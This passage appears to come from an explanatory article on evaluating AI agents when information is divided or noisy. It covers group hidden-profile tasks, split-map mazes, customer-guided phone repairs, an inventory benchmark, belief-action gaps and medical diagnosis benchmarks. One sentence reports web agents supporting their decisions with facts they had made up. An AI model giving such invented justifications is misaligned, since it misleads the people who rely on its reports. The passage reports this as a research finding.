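| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and it offers shelter and volunteers | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel (leader 3); a massive fire is blocking the truck (leader 4) |
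| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails, and the school lacks privacy | Nothing |

The first two private facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel, so the right choice is the driveway to North Hill. No leader can work this out alone, and the shared facts make North Hill look like the worst option. Psychologists call such tasks hidden profiles and have used them to study human groups since the 1980s.

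HiddenBench compares two conditions. In one, an agent gets all the facts and votes without discussion. In the other, each agent gets the shared facts and its own private ones, and the group discusses the problem before voting. Nobody tells the agents that their facts differ.

Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while agents in groups that had the facts divided among them did so 30.1% of the time. Every task has at least three options, so the groups did about as well as random guessing.

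Li, Naito and Shirado also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers. The table compares the groups with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on the same tasks.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

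GPT-4.1 outperforms people when it has all the facts but does worse than they do when the facts are divided. Three tasks are too few to establish this firmly, but a tester who compared the model with people only on complete information would have wrongly expected it to outperform them on divided information too.

### The facts that nobody mentions

Li, Naito and Shirado tested whether the groups fail because agents don't share what they know or because they can't combine the facts they hear. They had a program add everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents can clearly combine the facts once they are shared.

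In weaker groups, one agent would often propose the option that the shared facts favoured, and the others would agree before anyone had mentioned a private fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, tended to say when a point was new to it and to ask the others what other information they had.

Telling the agents about the problem helped only partly. In the three tasks that people also did, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 37% when the prompt explained that the agents had different information, and to 47% when it told them to share everything. Li, Naito and Shirado conclude that asking for disclosure isn't enough. However, their discussion prompt told the agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, and a village leader with eight facts can't easily fit them all into that space. Some of the failure may come from this length limit.

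A later study, *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), ran HiddenBench with a prompt telling each participant that the others hold private information the answer may depend on. This version tests whether agents can pool facts they know are divided, but no longer tests whether they would notice the division themselves, as deployed agents often must.

### How the choice of tasks affects the result

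GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks and was also tested on them. It produced 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 in which GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among them and they answered without discussion. The researchers added three tasks of their own and five from earlier research on people.

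This selection doesn't guarantee that discussion will fail, because the researchers looked only at votes cast before any discussion. It does guarantee that the shared facts point to a wrong answer, which may be rare in practice. Suppose they mislead a group in one decision out of ten, and that the group is right 30% of the time in those cases and 95% of the time in the others. Its overall accuracy is then

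$$0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.885.$$

The 30.1% figure therefore estimates how often a group of agents is right when the private facts are decisive and nothing indicates that those facts exist, so it is not a forecast of the group's accuracy in deployment.

The full-information score also partly reflects how the researchers selected tasks, at least for GPT-4.1, because they discarded tasks that it did poorly on when given all the facts. They did not filter tasks by other models' performance, and those models' scores with all the facts ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%.

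### Repairing the discussion

A simple set of rules recovers most of the loss. In Li, Naito and Shirado's protocol, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol doesn't reveal that the agents have different facts. On the same 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 went from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%. The gains may be somewhat overstated for the two Gemini models because their starting scores on these tasks were unusually low. Without the protocol, they averaged 55% and 39% on the full benchmark.

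The effect of other remedies depends on the model, so a tester can't assume that a fix for one model's discussions will work for another's. Making one of four agents argue against the rest raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the benchmark with 12 other models and added a program that manages the discussion. After each message, the program has every agent estimate how likely each option is. It then requests one of four things: a challenge to the leading answer, an explanation of a disagreement, a fact not yet mentioned, or a contribution from an agent that has said little. The table shows results for four of the models and the average of all 12, obtained with the version of the program that follows fixed rules.

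| Model | All facts, no discussion | Divided facts, ordinary discussion | Divided facts, managed discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95% | 43% | 100% |
| Mistral-24B | 91% | 47% | 96% |
| Phi-4 | 88% | 20% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36% | 19% | 29% |
| Average of 12 models | 70% | 27% | 83% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, still loses more than half its accuracy in an ordinary discussion, so the problem persists beyond the models of 2025. With a managed discussion, 11 of the 12 models do at least as well as when the agents have all the facts. This can happen because agents with all the facts vote immediately, while those in the managed discussion work through the evidence in stages. A full-information score is therefore not an upper limit on performance, as was also the case for the trained game-playing agents.

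The size of this advantage is uncertain because the two sets of results may not cover the same tasks. The scores for managed discussions are all multiples of 1/45, and the others are multiples of 1/195, which suggests different task sets. When Babu and colleagues removed one kind of request at a time, accuracy fell most when they removed the request to hear from quiet agents. This fits the finding that the agents mainly fail to mention what they know.

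### Half a map each

The village leaders have no sign that anything is missing. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, studied an easier case, in which each agent can see exactly where its information stops. They tested 32 language models on mazes of six by six squares, each in three versions:

- one agent with the whole map;
- one agent with two copies of the map, each with about half the squares replaced by question marks, which together show everything;
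- two copies of the same model with one of these half-maps each, who must talk and agree on every move.

The middle version, in which one model sees both half-maps, makes this a good paired test because it separates two causes of failure. A model that does badly on this version has trouble combining the half-maps, while a model that does well on it but badly in a pair has trouble working with a partner.

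A second model determines the agreed route from each conversation. The score is $(a-b)/a$, where $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and $b$ is the remaining distance to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

About half the models were nearly perfect with the whole map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did worse in pairs. The table shows results for some models paired with copies of themselves.

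| Model | Average score as a pair | Mazes solved as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

The gap isn't inherent in the task, since GPT-5 lost almost no performance in mazes of up to ten by ten squares. Its few failures came from the program that interprets the agreed route. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these mazes are probably too easy for current models. Claude Sonnet 4's score is also partly an artefact, because its pairs sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't handle.

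The weaker pairs often failed to agree on what their words referred to. In one conversation, a Grok-3 agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same either way, so neither agent noticed the mismatch at first. o3 usually opened by explaining its coordinate system, describing its half of the map, and asking for the rest. GPT-4.1 mini explained only its symbols and often didn't share its map.

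Across 53 pairings, those that did more to share and merge their maps and agree on the start and goal also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models do more of this sharing, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that sharing caused the success. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which o3 wrote only the first message and then handed over to GPT-4.1 mini. The pair did substantially better than two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, although o3 had seen only half the map and so couldn't have given away the route.

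An agent's score also depends on its partner and on who speaks first. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 then copied its partner's less careful style. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini spoke first. A single number for a model's ability to collaborate would not show these differences.

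### Knowing when to use a person

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer maze experiment that tests whether an agent involves a partner at the right moments. A model and a person each control a figure in the same maze, and the team wins when either figure reaches the target. On every turn, the model either moves its own figure or gives the move to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The model sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own figure.

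Working alone with the full map, GPT-5.6 Sol and Command A+ solved every maze, Qwen 3.8 27B solved 98% and Command R solved 22%. In the joint game, the three strong models nearly always took the first move themselves when their own route was no longer than the person's. When the person's route was two steps shorter, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen gave the first move to the person in 82.5% of games and Command A+ did so in 77.5%. Command R's choices didn't track how much shorter the person's route was.

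Here the full-map test was informative about behaviour with a partner, since it separated the three models that used the person sensibly from the one that didn't. But the strong models could calculate from the map that the person was closer, whereas an agent in the village task has to involve others without seeing what they can offer. The experiment was also small: the only participants were four of the paper's authors, and with four models we can't tell whether skill at mazes or something else about Command R made the difference.

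### Guiding a customer through a repair

In many jobs, the user knows things about the system and also controls part of it. A support agent can look up a customer's contract, but only the customer can see the phone's screen and switch off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in this situation. It models the situation as a decentralized POMDP, in which several parties act on one shared state and each gets its own observations.

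The test consists of 114 customer problems with phone service, mobile data or picture messages. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1, has 30 for the phone. In the normal version, the agent has to find out what is wrong by talking to the customer and then explain what to do. In the "no-user" version, it gets a written summary of the problem and controls all 43 tools itself.

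| Agent | Controls everything | Guides a customer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 52% | 34% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | about 67% | 42% | 25 points |

The figures in the first column are derived from the other two. Both models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents. The comparison is still worth copying because both versions involve the same problem and require the same repairs. Comparing different kinds of job would be misleading. For example, GPT-4.1 solved 74% of a set of retail tasks in which the customer only talks, but those tasks also differ from the phone repairs in many other ways.

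The no-user version isn't fully observable, since the agent still has to use its tools to find out the phone's settings. The difference therefore measures the added difficulty of working through another person, which includes having to explain each step as well as missing information.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people check 50 conversations, and the customer made errors in eight, three of which became impossible to solve as a result. At that rate, such errors could account for up to 6 points of the drop. Real customers make mistakes too, so a tester who wants a forecast shouldn't remove them all, but simulated mistakes may differ in kind or frequency. Agents generally did better with a customer described as comfortable with phones than with one described as a retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Trials with real users, such as patients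 who consult chatbots, are a better guide to what people leave out or misunderstand.

Some failures have nothing to do with the customer. Success rates fell in both versions as repairs needed more steps, and the gap between the versions shrank from 30–40 points on short repairs to less than 20 on long ones. Barres and colleagues also gave the agent the full list of necessary steps while leaving the customer in control of the phone. This helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so o4-mini was better at getting a customer to carry out a plan it was given.

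### One writer for both sides of a conversation

The easiest way to simulate a conversation is to have one model write the whole of it, but the result can be a poor guide to how two separate agents would do. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, demonstrated this with two models that are now long out of date, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. They used 90 social situations in which two characters have private goals, such as selling a chair for a good price or finding out whether they have a friend in common. They ran three versions:

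- One model knows everything about both characters and writes the full conversation.
- Two agents each play one character and know only that character's goals and secrets.
- Two agents each play one character but can also read the other's goals and secrets.

Another model, GPT-4, judged how well the characters achieved their goals. The single writer scored significantly higher than the two agents with private information.

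The third version, in which agents could read each other's information, helps to explain the single writer's advantage. When the characters were looking for a mutual friend, these agents did about as well as the single writer, so its advantage there came from knowing both characters' information. In bargaining, they did significantly worse, so the single writer must have had another advantage. It controlled both sides, so it could make the buyer accept whatever the seller offered. The single writer's conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the separate agents, who often walked away.

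In the search for a mutual friend, the single writer mentioned the right name after 13% of the conversation on average, compared with 39% for the separate agents. One of the single writer's characters makes small talk and then asks whether the other knows Jacob, the mutual friend. The separate agents can't do this because neither knows who the mutual friend is. In one conversation, an agent lists five of its friends and asks whether the other knows any of them, which looks clumsier but works.

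Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on more than a thousand conversations, each written by a single writer, and tested it as two separate agents. It reached a deal in 93% of bargaining conversations, probably because it had learned to be agreeable. It barely improved at finding mutual friends, where it had learned to ask about one name at a time, as if it had the information to pick the right one. The student drivers had the same problem, because their expert reacted to cars that they couldn't see.

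A tester who uses a simulated user should therefore run it separately from the agent, with its own information and the ability to refuse. Newer models still have trouble choosing what to reveal. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested whether models can send a message that informs an ally without revealing a secret to an opponent, and people scored up to four times as high as the models.

### Which results carry over

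None of these tests supports assuming that a model will keep its full-information score when the information is divided. The loss ranges from almost nothing for GPT-5 in the mazes to 75 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on HiddenBench. The two tests used different reasoning settings, which may account for some of the difference, but an agent in the mazes can also see from the question marks on its map what to ask for.

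The evidence is mixed on whether model rankings from tests with all the facts hold in group discussions. Li, Naito and Shirado report that accuracy with all the facts doesn't reliably predict accuracy in a group. Gemini models did better in groups than GPT models with similar individual scores, and the GPT-5 models did little better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The results of Babu and colleagues look more favourable, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 12 models between accuracy with all the facts and accuracy after an ordinary discussion. The correlation is still nearly 0.8 among the seven models that scored above 75% with all the facts. One exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 61% with all the facts, compared with 88% for Phi-4, but 35% in a group, compared with 20% for Phi-4.

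A tester can therefore use full-information scores to rule out models that can't solve the problem. These scores are less useful for choosing between good models from different developers, which may communicate differently. In the mazes, about half the models were nearly perfect with the whole map, so that test could hardly rank them, although their scores when working in pairs varied widely. On the phone repairs, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-4.1 in both versions, but two models are too few to draw a conclusion.

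Of the failures, only some appear in the fully informed test.

| Test | Failures also visible with full information or control | Failures visible only with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Group decisions | Drawing the wrong conclusion from the facts | Agreeing before anyone has shared a private fact |
| Mazes | Proposing a move through a wall | Using different coordinates; keeping the map to oneself |
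| Phone repairs | Losing track in long repairs | Failing to get the customer to describe or do the right thing |
| Social conversations | Unconvincing or repetitive dialogue | Asking questions that work only if one knows the answer |

A tester can find the failures in the last column by adding a fourth version to the maze study's three-part design. The first version gives one agent all the facts together, the second gives it the same facts in separate pieces, and the third divides them between two parties who know that they have different information. The fourth divides the facts without telling either party that their information differs. An agent that does well in the third and badly in the fourth can share information but doesn't notice when it needs to, and a standing instruction to ask what others know may be enough to fix that.

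## Noisy signals, correct diagnoses and wrong actions

An agent with unreliable signals can fail by misreading the situation, or by reading it correctly and still choosing a bad action. For example, a shopkeeper who runs out of umbrellas may have missed the forecast, or may have seen it and ordered too few. A fully observable test gives little evidence about the first kind of failure, because it has no noisy signals to misread. It may reveal the second kind, since an agent that acts badly on a correct reading may also do so when it can observe everything.

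### Running an importer for 26 weeks

STOCKTAKE, the inventory test by Deb and Krishnan, is meant to tell the two failures apart. A language model orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Customers want about 20 units a week. Shipping a unit through the Suez Canal costs \$4 and takes three weeks, while air freight costs \$15 and takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs \$20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs \$1 a week. The model must write down its reasons with every order.

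Six hidden processes drive the costs, and the model sees only their symptoms.

| Hidden process | What the model sees | Why it is hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Sales and a forecast | Noisy; a promotion and a seasonal rise start alike |
| Port | Days that ships wait for a berth | Noisy; a customs hold and new congestion start alike |
| Supplier | A punctuality scorecard | Always one grade better than the truth |
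| Suez Canal | Number of ships passing through | Exact, but a false alarm looks like the first week of a closure |
| Freight market | A price index and an outlook | Noisy |
| Product quality | Inspection results | Noisy |

The model's orders never affect these processes, so every agent faces the same disruptions and the same readings in a given scenario.

Deb and Krishnan compare each model with two policies. One ignores the symptoms and always orders enough to bring the total of stock and goods in transit up to about 93 units. The other receives the same weekly readings as the model and keeps an exact belief state for each process. Each week it simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of orders and precautions in all of them, and picks the cheapest. If $C$ is the total cost, the skill score is

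$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}.$$

In one scenario the simple rule cost \$9,101, the reference \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, which gives Claude a skill of 0.26.

### Why the reference shouldn't see more than the agent

The importer's reference policy is fair because it has no readings that the model lacks. *RetailBench* (2026) has seven language models each run a simulated supermarket for 180 days and compares them with a privileged policy, which, as Deb and Krishnan point out, reads data from inside the simulator. Even the strongest models finished far behind this policy, but some of the gap may be unavoidable loss, like the patient agent's 4.84 points in the tiger problem.

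Suppose that a planner that could see all six hidden processes could have run the importer in the scenario above for \$6,000 (an invented figure). Claude would have spent \$2,539 more than that planner and the fair reference \$932 more, so only the \$1,607 difference between Claude and the fair reference is due to Claude.

The \$1,607 still combines two failures. Claude may have drawn worse conclusions than the reference from the same readings, or drawn the same conclusions and ordered badly. To separate these, Deb and Krishnan had another language model read the written reasons and list, for each week, which of the six processes the agent described as a current problem. They then compared the lists with the true states.

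### One week at the port

The reference policy updates its beliefs by predicting and then correcting, like the robot in the row of four squares. In the port's hidden process, each week a clear port starts to build a queue with probability 0.06, a port with a growing queue becomes congested with probability 0.30, and a congested port stays congested with probability 0.85, for eight weeks at most.

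Suppose the policy is sure that a queue is building up. Its prediction for the next week is a 30% chance of congestion. Then the dashboard shows a wait of ten days. Assume, for illustration, that a wait this long occurs in 60% of congested weeks and 10% of other weeks. The probability of congestion becomes

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.10} = 0.72.$$

The manager should probably still keep ordering. A new order takes three weeks to arrive, and the chance that the port is congested now and stays so until then is only $0.72 \times 0.85^3 = 0.44$. Deb and Krishnan note that stopping orders until the port clears is the costly choice, because orders placed during the congestion arrive as it ends.

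### Naming the problem and losing money anyway

Four models each played 50 scenarios once, for a total of 283 disruptions per model. The last two columns show how often the importer ran out of stock in weeks with a disruption, split by whether the model had correctly named a disrupted process.

| Model | Disruptions detected | Average skill | Cheaper than the simple rule | Out of stock, problem named | Out of stock, problem not named |
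|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |

All four models detected most disruptions, usually in the week they began. Yet two of them spent more on average than a rule that doesn't use symptoms. In the scenarios with long port congestion and rising demand, the importer ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks that the model had diagnosed correctly.

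The models' written reasons show errors in opposite directions. In the scenario where Claude scored 0.26, it identified the port's problems in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 the importer had been out of stock for two weeks, but Claude ordered nothing because it counted 104 units stuck behind the congested port as ample supply. DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure in a scenario where its skill was −1.45. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in units and ordered 80 more. It already had 117 on the way and needed only about 20 per week. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never fixed its rate in advance, though its reasons mentioned the high prices.

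### Was the diagnosis really correct?

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting, not in reading the state. The stockouts are weak evidence for this. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it diagnosed a disruption than in weeks when it missed one, but the diagnosis is very unlikely to have caused the stockouts. As Deb and Krishnan say, a disruption severe enough to notice is also more likely to cause a stockout. A stockout may also result from an order placed weeks earlier, before the model had anything to notice. The skill scores are better evidence, but they have problems too.

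The reference policy is given the true probabilities with which the hidden processes change, while the models get only a description in words. In the port example, a manager who thought only 5% of growing queues lead to congestion would calculate a probability of 24% from the same reading, instead of 72%. The reference policy allows air freight only when it estimates the port risk at above 30%. A manager who applied that rule to the lower estimate would do nothing, which is a sensible action based on a wrong belief. The skill score would include the extra cost without showing that the wrong belief caused it.

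A model can also name a problem correctly without having accurate beliefs about it. Claude correctly named the port congestion, but when it skipped its order, it wrote that it hoped conditions would ease by the following week. If it expected the congestion to be brief, it misjudged the state of the port.

The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms. A model that named all six processes every week would detect every disruption without delay. DeepSeek and Grok were the quickest to name problems and had the lowest skill, so they may have spent money on problems that didn't exist. Deb and Krishnan have evidence against such wasted spending only for Claude. In the nine scenarios where Claude did worse than the simple rule, about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with a real disruption.

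The experiment therefore shows that noticing a disruption is not enough, but it doesn't establish how much of the loss comes from poor decisions. To measure this, a tester could run each scenario twice more, once giving the model the reference policy's belief state and once the true states. If the model did almost as badly with the true states, its decisions would be at fault, and a fully observable test would have revealed the problem. If the true states or the reference policy's beliefs helped a lot, the main problem would be how the model interprets the signals.

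The scores are also a poor forecast of performance in ordinary business, because Deb and Krishnan discarded scenarios in which their two policies cost nearly the same. The ranking also changes within the test. Claude beat GPT-5.4 by 0.54 to 0.21 when disruptions were short and separate, but lost by 0.33 to 0.86 when three or more overlapped. Some of this may be chance, since each scenario was run once and only 11 scored scenarios had short, separate disruptions.

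### Using the agent's own beliefs

Another way to separate reading from acting is to calculate what the agent should have done given its own beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) did this with three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one of the games, a model and its opponent each choose A or B in every round. The model knows the payoffs and the opponent's past choices, but not the fixed probabilities with which the opponent chooses. To estimate the model's beliefs about these probabilities, the researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the probabilities from the network's internal activity.

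In about 95% of games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The same pattern appeared when the models stated their beliefs in words, which helps address the concern that a probe might pick up information the model doesn't use as a belief. Part of the problem was a preference for whichever action was labelled A, which persisted when the researchers relabelled the actions.

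These are older models, and the prompt asked for a single letter with no explanation. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed with two actions but reopened with three. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models read signals less accurately as games went on. By the tenth round of the A-or-B games, the correlation between changes in a model's decoded belief and the correct Bayesian changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. In a poker game and a game about finding a hidden impostor, this took only three turns. A short test could therefore make an agent seem better at reading signals than it will be in a long deployment.

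### The same fault with nothing hidden

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for this fault in a fully observable task. They had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, with the complete map in view at every step. They used probes to estimate the model's belief $b$ about the state, and inferred from its choices how much it valued the situation each action would lead to, written $g(s,a)$. The belief–action gap for a chosen action $a$ is then

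$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s b(s)\,g(s,a') - \sum_s b(s)\,g(s,a).$$

The gap is how much value the model loses, by its own standards, by not taking the best action for its belief. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway.

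So this fault can occur even when nothing is hidden, and a tester can find it by asking for the agent's view of the state as well as its action. The sizes of the gaps are much less certain. After the model had reasoned, the probe identified its exact position in only 13% of held-out states. The inferred values predicted 45% of its actions, compared with 25% for guessing.

The reasons an agent writes, in STOCKTAKE or elsewhere, may partly be justifications for a decision it has already made. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. In almost all of the 753 decisions where the model stated a choice in its text, its preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

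### When it makes sense not to act on a belief

A mismatch between beliefs and actions isn't always a fault. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,080 recorded games of Werewolf in which one language model, deepseek-chat, controlled all nine players. A separate program produced the beliefs, using hand-written rules to update the probability of each player's role after every claim, vote or death. In some versions, players saw these probabilities before they acted.

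The players who saw the beliefs acted against the top suspect only 21% of the time. That figure overstates the gap between knowing and doing because it includes the werewolves, who know their teammates and have good reason not to vote for them. The rate was 9% when only the werewolves received the beliefs and 37% when only their opponents did. The opponents' top suspect was a werewolf just 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess, so a player could reasonably follow other clues. A prompt that insisted on acting against the top suspect raised the rate from 25% to 28%. The werewolves' opponents won 36% of games with that prompt and 41% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

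The beliefs seemed to help the werewolves' opponents. In 200 pairs of games matched by random seed, they won 20.5% of games without the beliefs and 39.0% when every player received them. The witch, a player on their side who can poison one suspect, also killed the wrong person in 4 games instead of 22, largely because she used the poison less often. But the opponents won 31% of games when only the werewolves received the beliefs, compared with 25% when only the opponents did. Gao and colleagues therefore don't attribute the improvement to better inference, and propose testing shuffled beliefs to see whether accuracy matters.

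### Several disturbances at once

In deployment, noise often comes with other changes. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines four difficulties in one grid game, where an agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door within 200 steps.

- It sees only the five-by-five area around it. Some cells stay unknown until it pays energy to measure them, and some tiles have undisclosed effects.
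- Its view contains errors, with up to 20% of cells misread, and up to 10% of its moves fail.
- Hazards spread, conditions change every 25 steps, and the agent is moved to another place every 50.
- After 100 steps its own abilities change, so that moves may fail more often or sensing may cost more.

Each model played 50 games at each of three grid sizes.

| Model | Won, 6×6 | Won, 8×8 | Won, 10×10 | Steps per win, 6×6 | Steps per win, 10×10 |
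|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 43 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 35 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 31 | 53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 23 | 42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 110 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro comes first on the small and large grids but third on the middle one. GPT-5.2 is well ahead of GPT-5 mini on the two smaller grids and slightly behind it on the largest. These reversals could be due to chance, since the difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of nearly 10 points, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka may be right that they show success depends on whether a model's strategy suits the conditions. Only Qwen3's failure is clear. It spent many of its early steps, and most of its energy, testing tiles, while the other models looked around first.

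GPT-5 mini seems the most efficient, but each model's average covers only the games it won. If GPT-5 mini won mainly easy games, its low step counts are weak evidence of efficiency. The results are also weak evidence of how winning agents cope with a change in their own abilities, because each of the four stronger models won before step 100 on average.

The researchers also varied one difficulty at a time with the others switched off. GPT-5.2 seemed to do better with moderate noise than with none, and to play almost perfectly when the game moved it every ten steps. But each result is based on five games. A model with a true win rate of 60% would win at least four out of five games in about a third of such samples, and at most two in about another third.

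Nobody calculated the best possible score either. The usual map has only two key fragments, so the agent must get the third from an unknown cell or from one of two special tiles. Each tile produces a fragment half the time if the agent has enough energy. On a map without unknown cells, if each tile can be used only once, perfect play would win only 75% of games, so some of the losses are probably unavoidable. Because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka neither recorded the models' beliefs nor ran the game with the whole grid visible, we can't tell from their results whether the models misread the grid or chose badly.

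### Guidance that may be wrong

Advice is another signal that can be unreliable. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, present MIRAGE, a benchmark for language model agents that receive imperfect guidance. Such an agent needs to weigh advice against its own evidence. Suppose the café robot is 80% sure that a can is on the table, and a colleague says it is on the counter, the only other possibility. If the colleague is right 70% of the time, the probability that the can is on the table is still

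$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63,$$

so the robot should try the table first. If the colleague is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.31 and the robot should go to the counter.

A robot that sees the can doesn't need advice, and one that always receives correct advice can succeed by always following it. So to test whether an agent weighs advice properly, testers have to make some of the advice wrong and vary how often it is wrong.

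*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) describes a different benchmark also called MIRAGE. Eight agents attempted 750 tasks that required them to investigate websites before deciding. They often reached the right part of a site but failed to extract the decisive evidence. Instructions on how to investigate improved their searches, but did not improve their decisions when the evidence contradicted first impressions. In 12.6% of the runs, the agent supported its decision with facts it had made up. A tester who judges an agent's knowledge by its written reasons should therefore check those reasons against what the agent saw.

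## Trials with people and evidence from deployed systems

In most of the tests so far, a program played the customer, the colleague or the supply chain. Medicine lets us check how far such results apply to people, because researchers have tested the same skill, diagnosis, with complete written cases, with cases that reveal facts only on request, and with members of the public.

### Cases that reveal facts on request

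A typical medical licensing exam question gives the patient's history, examination findings and test results all at once, so a language model answering it never has to decide what to find out. Two benchmarks from 2024, MediQ and AgentClinic, were early attempts to test models in simulated patient encounters instead. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that MediQ's cases are only a few sentences long, and that the models it tests can question the patient but not order tests. They add that AgentClinic draws on multiple-choice questions about medical images.

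Their own benchmark, SDBench, uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal chose these cases, each several pages long, because they are difficult and instructive. The player, a physician or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole file and reveals only what the player asks for. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. Another model marks the diagnosis on a five-point scale, where 4 and 5 count as correct. The benchmark also adds up what the visits and tests would have cost.

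Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diseases with their probabilities, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The list is a rough belief state, and choosing tests by how much they could change it is a simple form of belief-space planning.

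### What a score of 83% measures

The latest results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the benchmark's complex cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

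The physicians are a fair baseline in that they could get the same facts from the same gatekeeper. But the comparison doesn't separate diagnoses missed by asking the wrong questions from those missed by not knowing the disease. Lack of knowledge probably explains part of the physicians' deficit, since those with reference materials scored 14 points higher than those without, although both groups could get the same information about the patient.

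The costs in the 2025 version of the study are better evidence about gathering information. The physicians in that version had no references and attempted only the 56 most recent cases.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
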